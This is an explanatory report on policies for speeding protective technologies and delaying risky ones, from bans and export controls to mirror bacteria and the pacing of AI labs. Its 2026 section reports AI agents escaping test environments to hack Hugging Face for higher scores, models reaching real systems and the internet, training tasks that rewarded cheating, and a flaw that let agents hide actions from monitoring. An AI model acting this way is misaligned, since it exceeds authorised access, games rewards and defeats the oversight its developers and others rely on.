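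A purchase commitment creates the missing market. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Companies already had suitable vaccines or were close to finishing them, so the money did more to expand supply than to prompt new research. Frontier, a group of companies that pledged $925 million in 2022 to buy carbon removal by 2030, is a harder test of purchase commitments. The companies hope to pay for the early doublings of production, as Germany did for solar power, but there is far less evidence that the cost of carbon removal will keep falling.

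Standards can create demand for protective technology at almost no cost to the public budget, as government deadlines have done for encryption that resists quantum computers. They work badly if the technology isn't ready, because companies then comply with whatever test the regulator can write, even if passing it provides little protection.

Liability gives companies a reason to buy protection without a regulator having to choose it for them, but it can also discourage other companies from supplying that protection. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects led several American manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines, and in 1986 Congress set up a compensation scheme that shielded the remaining manufacturers from most claims. Liability is therefore more useful against the makers of a risky technology than against the makers of its remedy.

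Extra funding also achieves more in some fields than in others. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade, but Sandberg considers them bad models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He regards it as a good sign if a technology is unglamorous, because early work in a neglected field often yields the largest gains. By this reasoning, a few million pounds might achieve more if spent on better masks or air filters than on a popular field, though a field may also be neglected because nobody has found a promising approach.

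### Why software and one-off projects may not follow the same curve

Solar panels are small and nearly identical, and factories make them by the million, so manufacturers have a chance to improve them with each new batch. A nuclear power station takes years to build and often differs from the last one, which may be part of the reason nuclear power hasn't become cheaper. Way and colleagues warn that such differences explain only a small fraction of why some technologies improve faster than others, so a small, repeatable product won't necessarily succeed.

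A one-off system may never go through enough doublings of cumulative production for a learning curve to lower its cost much. If only one country has a national network for detecting new diseases, ten doublings would require 1,024 networks, several times the number of countries. But the networks use test kits and sequencing machines, which factories can make in large numbers. A funder could help lower the cost of this equipment by buying more of it.

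Almost all the cost of software is in writing the first copy, so buying a million more copies of a secure program does not make the next secure program cheaper. Programmers learn from new problems and from users who report failures. To speed up the development of a protective program, a funder should therefore usually pay for research, testing and maintenance rather than for more copies.

Safe and risky software may also share most of their underlying knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that improving fossil fuel technology does little to improve renewable energy, and the argument for steering research depends on this assumption. It holds less well in AI, as reinforcement learning from human feedback showed, so subsidising "safe" research may advance both safe and risky software.

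Harmful software is also harder to withdraw than a physical product. An old refrigerator eventually breaks, and its owner buys one with a different coolant. A program doesn't wear out, and anyone who has kept a copy can share it. Automatic updates can deliver a safer program to millions of people within days, but they don't reach people who prefer the dangerous version.

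## Delaying a risky technology: methods, record and competitors

When no defence or substitute can be ready in time, people can still try to delay the risky technology. They have often tried this, with mixed results, and delay is hardest when developers are competing.

### Five ways to slow a technology

A ban makes it illegal to develop, sell or use a technology. Sandberg observes that research and business are more sensitive to bans than the technology itself, because scientists want grants and prestige, and companies fear lawsuits. Criminals have already accepted the legal risk. A badly designed ban can therefore stop careful people from working on a technology while careless people continue. Decades of drug enforcement have not stopped people from making and selling recreational drugs, and smugglers and illicit chemists have kept inventing. But scientific research on the same drugs fell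 drastically, and work on psychedelics is only now recovering.

Limiting funding is a milder method. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. This cut off most federal support for embryonic stem cell research, although a 2001 policy allowed support for work on 61 existing cell lines. Private funders carried on, and some states paid for research to keep it from moving overseas. Funding limits are less effective when others are willing to pay, so they work best on projects that only a government can afford, such as a giant particle accelerator.

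Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, American officials can issue secrecy orders, which stop inventors from publishing patents that would harm national security. They used the system for a method of separating isotopes with lasers, which could help a country enrich uranium. Sandberg reports that secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and that they reduced later inventions and products even after officials lifted the orders. But an order can't prevent somebody else from discovering the same thing, and officials have to recognise the danger first. Soviet censors failed to do so when they released Ufimtsev's radar research.

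Governments can also control materials or equipment. They failed to keep the basic principles of the atomic bomb secret, but a bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make without specialised plants. Governments can also restrict something outside the technology itself, such as payments. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get around it, but Sandberg thinks it prevented an online gambling industry from developing around American customers.

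In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree to stop some of their own work. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied, and after a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they resumed most of the work under safety rules. The field was small, its members cared what the others thought, and they expected the wait to be short. A moratorium does little to restrain researchers who are outside the group or who think the danger is imaginary.

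### What an imperfect ban achieves

Bostrom began his 2002 case for changing the order in which technologies are developed by arguing that bans are weak, since a single breach could be fatal with some technologies. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. He writes that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them.

He also suggests that public opposition stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to explore, even though they had commercial potential and no law singled them out. His point holds even if that expense means they had no great commercial potential, because commercial potential then depends on public opinion as well as engineering. He leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity.

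A ban that some laboratories ignore can still reduce risk, but it reduces it less if those laboratories are the most careless. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is then about 9.5 percent. If a ban stops eight of the laboratories, that chance falls to 2 percent. Suppose instead that the two laboratories that ignore the ban are the most careless and account for half the danger. The chance then falls only to 4.9 percent.

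Either reduction is worth having, even if a single accident would be irreversible. But Bostrom is right that the remaining risk accumulates. A risk of 0.2 percent a year adds up to 18 percent over a century. An imperfect ban mostly gains time, so much of its value depends on whether anyone uses that time to build a defence.

### When bans work

Sandberg concludes from his historical examples that bans can work when a technology requires large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are large, and when many parties are involved.

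Weak demand can be enough by itself to delay a technology. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted to do it.

The table applies Sandberg's conditions to four cases. He drew the conditions partly from encryption and blinding lasers, so those two cases can illustrate them but hardly confirm them. Chipmaking machines and mirror bacteria are fairer tests.

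| Case | Large, visible facilities or obvious use | Weak demand | Single point of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | Largely failed within a decade |
| Blinding lasers | Use is obvious | Yes | No | Has largely held |
| Chipmaking machines | Yes | No | Nearly | Has slowed China, with leaks |
| Mirror bacteria | For now | Mostly | No | Too early to judge |

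### Encryption exports

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials worried about crime and national security. American companies often sold strong encryption at home and a much weaker version abroad.

US export controls on encryption software failed because people can easily copy a program and can write a new one anywhere. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

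Encryption is also defensive, so the export controls partly delayed a technology that reduces risk. They also led to a weak export version of encryption, which many web servers continued to accept long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using this version and then read the supposedly secure traffic.

### Blinding lasers

A protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in October 1995 and in force since July 1998, bans the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Sandberg, called this the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle.

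Lasers are small and fairly cheap, and the protocol has no inspectors. The protocol has probably held because armies have other ways to disable soldiers and would rather not be known for blinding them. A pattern of eye injuries would also be hard to hide. Companies have since developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which Sandberg thinks may partly get around the protocol.

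It is hard to tell how much the protocol prevented. If armies had little use for blinding lasers, few might have bought them anyway. But the Red Cross believed in 1995 that production and proliferation were imminent. A ban may be most useful at this stage, when a weapon is feasible but no army yet depends on it.

### Chipmaking machines

Making the most advanced computer chips requires machines that print extremely fine patterns with light. One Dutch company, ASML, has a de facto monopoly on the best of these machines. Nielsen reports that in 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and that similar restrictions were still in place in early 2024.

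China badly wants advanced chips, so the policy relies on the other two conditions rather than on weak demand. The machines are enormous and almost impossible to sell in secret, and a government that can influence one company, ASML, controls nearly the whole supply. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade, perhaps several decades. They also gave him different explanations for the monopoly, which suggests that it would be hard to create one deliberately for another technology.

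China has partly worked around the controls by using older equipment. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made without ASML's best machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. If that report is right, the estimate of several decades looks too long. The restrictions also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own machines, so they may have shortened the delay they were meant to create.

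This delay may not reduce risk. Chips have many harmless uses, and slowing one country's AI gives its competitors a longer lead without ensuring that they use it to improve safety.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use one form of each almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check.

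In December 2024, 38 scientists (the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. Several of them had seen creating such organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to thirty years.

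They want scientists to stop work aimed at creating a mirror organism that can live and reproduce, but to remain free to make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some research is harder to classify. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in which cells make proteins, could help produce such drugs, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. *Mirror life research trajectories*, from the American research organisation RAND, says there is no established mechanism for deciding which of this research to restrict and which to monitor.

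By late 2026, scientific agreement on mirror life was much firmer than political agreement. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, but adds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026 and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. No binding international agreement against creating mirror life seems to exist yet.

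RAND has also proposed an American strategy, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. RAND argues that people must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defence may be impossible afterwards. Secrecy would not work, since the materials and skills are available around the world. The United States should therefore share risk assessments with other scientific powers, especially China. A bloc of American allies acting alone might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. Working with China in this way is nearly the opposite of the policy on chipmaking machines.

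Sandberg's conditions give some reason for optimism. Making a mirror bacterium would currently take major investment and major scientific advances, and few people want one. But the cost will probably fall, and RAND points out that someone might reject the warnings, trust their own containment or want a weapon. The closest precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, which also came early and met little resistance. However, breaking that protocol would injure people on one battlefield, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium might spread worldwide.

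Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the danger is uncertain. British science advisers have noted that mirror bacteria's reversed structure might make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. This uncertainty is a reason to study the danger without building the organism, but it also makes it more likely that some laboratory will eventually judge the risk acceptable.

### The unilateralist's curse

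One dissenting laboratory would be enough to create a mirror organism, so the unilateralist's curse applies to laboratories as it does to funders. Suppose *n* actors each decide independently whether to go ahead with something harmful, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If twenty actors each independently have a 5 percent chance of mistakenly taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

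Sharing information helps because an actor who learns that nineteen others considered the same step and refused has a strong reason to reconsider. A rule that nobody may proceed unless at least two of the twenty independently favour the step would lower the chance of a harmful decision from 64 to 26 percent. Requiring three would lower it to about 8 percent.

These figures assume that the actors make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed study, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is lower, but requiring several approvals also helps less.

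The same arithmetic favours protective projects. Suppose twenty funders independently consider a good proposal for a new kind of mask, and each has a 20 percent chance of seeing its value. The chance that at least one funds it is 99 percent. One funder may not have enough money to finish the project, but can pay for a first trial that persuades the others.

Requiring several approvals for everything would do harm. If each of twenty funders independently has a 5 percent chance of approving a project, requiring two approvals instead of one would cut the project's chance of going ahead from 64 to 26 percent, whether it is protective or dangerous. The extra approvals should apply only to steps whose harm would spread widely and be hard to reverse, such as releasing an organism.

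### Why a developer that slows alone may lose

The unilateralist's curse can occur even if everyone wants the same outcome. When developers compete, one may also have a reason not to slow down even if it knows it would be safer for everyone to do so.

Suppose two AI companies compete in a market worth 100. If both slow down or both continue at full speed, they share the market equally. If only one continues, it takes 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that continues also imposes an expected loss of 30 on each of them, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

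| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −20, B gets 60 |
| **A continues** | A gets 60, B gets −20 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Whatever B does, A gains 10 by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and each ends up with −10, although each would have had 50 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the AI companies' situation.

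A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem if neither company can check whether the other is keeping it. Suppose they agree that either may resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. A cheater that is caught early then gets −10 instead of 60. If *q* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 60 − 70*q* on average, which is less than the 50 from honesty once *q* exceeds about 14 percent. On these figures, even fairly weak verification would be enough without fines. It would have to be stronger if cheaters could gain a lasting advantage before anyone noticed.

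This arrangement fails if a company does not believe in the danger. The company expects a payoff of 90 if it continues alone and 50 if everyone continues, so it loses nothing by cheating, even if it is sure to be caught. An agreement with such a company needs penalties. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the fine has to be more than 40 to deter cheating. Arguments about whether to pause AI are therefore partly arguments about evidence, because shared evidence of danger makes an agreement easier to enforce.

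A developer that is six months ahead of everyone else can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy makes sense for a company that expects rivals to take its place if it pauses. But if every leading company adopted it and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however dangerous their models became.

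### What the AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of their own work in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

| Company and work paused | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training tasks | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month from April |
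| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Its models had gained access to real computer systems | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October |

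In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a security test. It soon found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

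During the delay, OpenAI's engineers isolated risky work from the internet and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on its stronger models, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and they compare two different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

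Another incident followed within weeks, in September, when a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The defensive work done during the August pause had evidently been incomplete.

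Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the launch probably cost OpenAI more than the training pauses, which customers never saw, because customers would have paid for the product.

Anthropic's longest pause came before any public incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that some tasks rewarded models for cheating. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing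 most new product features.

After Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it paused some of its riskier training and outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It used the time to build a program that detects and blocks escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can slow down alone for a few weeks and do useful work in that time, but much weaker evidence that one could do so for a year. Other research continued throughout, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models. Both companies had similar incidents in the same summer, so neither fell far behind the other. They also had selfish reasons to pause, since a company whose agents attack other businesses risks lawsuits and lost customers.

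Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, a modest sum for a company of its size. The new monitoring is an ongoing expense, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A competitor without such monitoring would not have to pay this.

### The July letter and the government response

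In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories acknowledged that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording.

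The letter fits the prisoner's dilemma well. A company that expects to lose by slowing alone can still want everyone to slow down together. Asking for coordination requires little sacrifice, so the letter is better evidence of the employees' fears than of what their employers would give up. Anthropic made a more specific request in August, for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. "Lawful" matters because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law, so governments would probably have to take part.

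The US government had already imposed some delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. A government can slow a company without waiting for the company's rivals to agree, but restricting one company at a time can let a rival take the lead.

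In September 2026, state lawmakers called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly). Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. The US government also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Neither measure commits anyone to slow down, although outside auditors could eventually supply some of the verification that an agreement to do so would need.

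OpenAI has already given outsiders a limited version of this role. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed its internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Checking whether a rival has resumed training would be even harder, because the rival would have a reason to hide it.

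Competition with China is the most common argument against an American slowdown. Axios reports that companies and officials fear losing the lead, particularly as Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run. Limiting China's supply of chipmaking machines may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more room to pause. But it may also make China less willing to join an agreement. Without an agreement, an American pause could last only as long as the lead did.

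### The costs of delay

The most obvious drawback of delaying a technology is that people go without its benefits while they wait. About 40 percent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so even a rumour of a long pause could be expensive. Delay can also hold up work that protects people. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

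Delay can also concentrate power. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes Sandbrink and colleagues' warning that delay may be difficult if a technology "is not led by a single or a handful of coordinating actors". People who want to be able to delay a technology therefore have a reason to limit how many actors develop it. An agreement between today's leading AI companies would be easier to enforce if new companies could not enter the market, which would also benefit the leading companies.

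Like Canada's dairy lobby, the American music and film industries sought restrictions to protect their own business. Sandberg mentions that they supported bills in Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. Those bills failed, but the music industry won restrictions on digital audio tape recorders for home use. An AI company that calls for strict rules may fear its own technology and still benefit from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A regulator can't determine which motive is stronger, but it can ask whether the rule would reduce the danger as much if it exempted smaller competitors.

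A delay does less harm if it exempts protective work. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment projects first so that they could resume before the rest. A government could similarly restrict experiments that make viruses more transmissible while keeping vaccine laboratories open. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as protective, and OpenAI made that decision for its own projects.

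## How long a delay is worth having

A delay is worth extending by another month only if the reduction in future risk outweighs the harm done by waiting. That harm includes the danger people face during the month and the benefits they go without.

Suppose a new technology would carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if introduced today, and safety research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. Other dangers meanwhile carry a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The best delay is then about 14 years. By then the technology's risk is below 5 percent, and another year's wait would add more risk from other dangers than research would remove. But if each year of waiting also forfeits 1.5 percent of the value of a good outcome, the best delay is only about two years. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree widely about how long to wait.

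This calculation assumes that people know how dangerous the technology is. Often they don't, and a delay may help them find out.

### Adopting slowly while people learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many industries could adopt a technology such as generative AI. The technology raises productivity but may also do harm, and society learns about the harm over time. They find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

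They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful, but it also makes a mistake more damaging, so there is more to gain from learning about the harm before relying on the technology.

Companies adopt a new technology at the wrong pace if other people bear part of the damage it causes. A rule that treats every industry alike helps, but is usually not enough. For example, a uniform tax on AI would discourage a film recommendation service as much as a system that controls a power grid. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

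### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, while in other models it learns by using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. For example, doctors may discover a drug's rare side effect only after treating a million people, and one that develops slowly only after ten years, however many people they treat.

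If people can't reverse the spread of a technology, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, learning by doing is risky. Learning by waiting avoids this risk but postpones the technology's benefits.

An example shows why irreversibility makes restraint valuable. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a technology is safe and brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 30 percent chance that it causes harm of 20 a year. On average, using it fully is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 a year, so it seems worth adopting. The table shows the average total over two years if people learn after the first year whether the technology is safe. In one case they can learn this by waiting, and in the other only by using the technology.

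| Choice in the first year | If waiting reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Use it fully | 2 | 2 |
| Don't use it | 7 | 1 |
| Use it at a tenth of full scale | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If waiting a year reveals whether a technology is safe, people who hold back can then choose to adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 7 on average. If they could withdraw the technology after adopting it, using it fully at once would be worth 8, so holding back would have no advantage. If people can learn whether it is safe only by using it, waiting achieves little and a small trial is much better.

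The example assumes that a trial at a tenth of full scale does a tenth of the harm. That may be true of a drug, but not of a mirror bacterium that could spread from a single laboratory.

### What a speed limit can guarantee

A company that develops a technology may know more about its dangers than the regulator does but care less about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what rule would protect society best if the regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly what it wants.

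One proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may have scaled up a technology by each date. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap never falls, and how much it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

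Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path it would choose itself. The rest of the proof shows that society does at least as well when the company knows more. The company either keeps up with the limit or goes slower, and it goes slower only if it has seen or expects to see evidence that makes caution worthwhile. Since the company cares less about harm than society does, caution that benefits the company benefits society too.

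Their second theorem shows that if there are only finitely many possible levels of the technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. If a rule instead lowered a company's taxes as it approached the cap, the company might keep expanding despite worrying private evidence, and the regulator would later want to change the rule.

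Both theorems assume that the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is. A vaccine maker that fears lawsuits may be too cautious, and a speed limit can't make it go faster. They also assume that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. The theorems establish what kind of rule to use but don't determine what the speed limit should be.

Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, which weakens that judgement.

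Besides letting people learn about the danger, a delay can give them time to reduce it, for example through vaccines or AI safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that their results still hold in that case. In their extended model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but this may happen more slowly once people use it widely. That is a reason to work on protection before the technology spreads.

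### Proposals for pacing AI

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded to the letter from AI company employees with *How to pace the US frontier*. The group tentatively proposed four ways for the US government to slow AI development. Three of them restrict how companies use compute, meaning computer chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

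| Proposal | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help with it | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
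| Cap on risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Companies would press assessors for low estimates |

The group would solve the difficulty with safety research by making companies publish it. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might avoid experiments that reveal valuable secrets, even if those would be the most useful for safety.

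The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk the best of the four if regulators can carry it out well, because it slows companies only when doing so reduces danger. The proposed cap is still very high. American aviation rules allow a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, whereas this cap would allow a 1 in 100 chance each month of something far worse.

Competition limits how long any American delay could last. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

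In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Gan describes it, Amodei argued that slower progress in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and understanding how models work. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, and Anthropic committed to the first of these.

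### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

A government that promises both to limit the danger and to stay ahead of a rival may be unable to do both. Gan, an economist, models this problem for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model caps the hazard rate and sets a deadline for each stage of progress.

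Gan's main scenario takes its most important figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The rival allows 12 months of delay, so the laboratory has 30 months in all.

Without any safety research, operating the final model would bring a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would happen after about eleven days on average. The ceiling on the hazard rate is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard about 57-fold, or halve it nearly six times.

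If the laboratory used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The full reduction would take at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take at least 34.4 months and the laboratory would miss the deadline. To meet it, productivity would have to be at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the assumed value.

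Below that level, no policy lets the laboratory keep both promises. Even at 0.57, it would have no compute left to develop the final model, so a workable plan needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than that.

### Why learning first can work

Gan plans to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the development path the laboratory would have taken at full speed. Every stage therefore comes exactly a year later, which just meets the deadline.

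The plan depends on compute growing quickly. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If the laboratory starts with 100 units and needs half of them for full-speed development, a year later it will have 400 units and need only 50, or 12.5 percent, to continue at the same pace. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research.

With this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If Gan's assumption is right, the chance under the plan is 2 percent.

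Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The percentage is low because AI services become much more valuable in the later years. Customers would lose all of the value in the first two years, since the laboratory would not serve them until month 30.

A government that had better evidence about safety research could impose a cheaper plan.

| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out, relative to Gan's assumption | Can it promise both? | Loss of service value over five years |
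|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

In the cheapest plan, the laboratory works exclusively on safety for only 7.5 months, then gives 39 percent of its compute to customers. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent, because the laboratory uses its more productive research to serve customers sooner rather than to reduce risk further.

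The plan's weakest part is probably its assumption that compute keeps growing whatever the laboratory does. AI companies buy chips partly with money from customers or from investors who expect customers. A company that sold nothing for two and a half years might be unable to quadruple its compute each year, unless a government paid for it.

Early safety research must also stay useful for later models. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as AI advances over the period, learning first is worthwhile only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

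### How much depends on guesses

Nobody has measured how much a month of AI safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derives an assumed rate from the AI Futures Project's guess, given only "for the sake of example", that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to have that effect, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

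Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, with the same ceiling and equally productive research, the final hazard would be about 4.4 times the ceiling instead of 57 times. Full-time safety research could then close the gap in about six months instead of 17. But when the risk is lower, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, which keeps the ratio at 57. The 17.2-month figure therefore depends as much on how strict the government chooses to be as on how dangerous AI is.

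The ceiling is also less protective than it sounds. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the full 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Gan's plan is much safer because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time.

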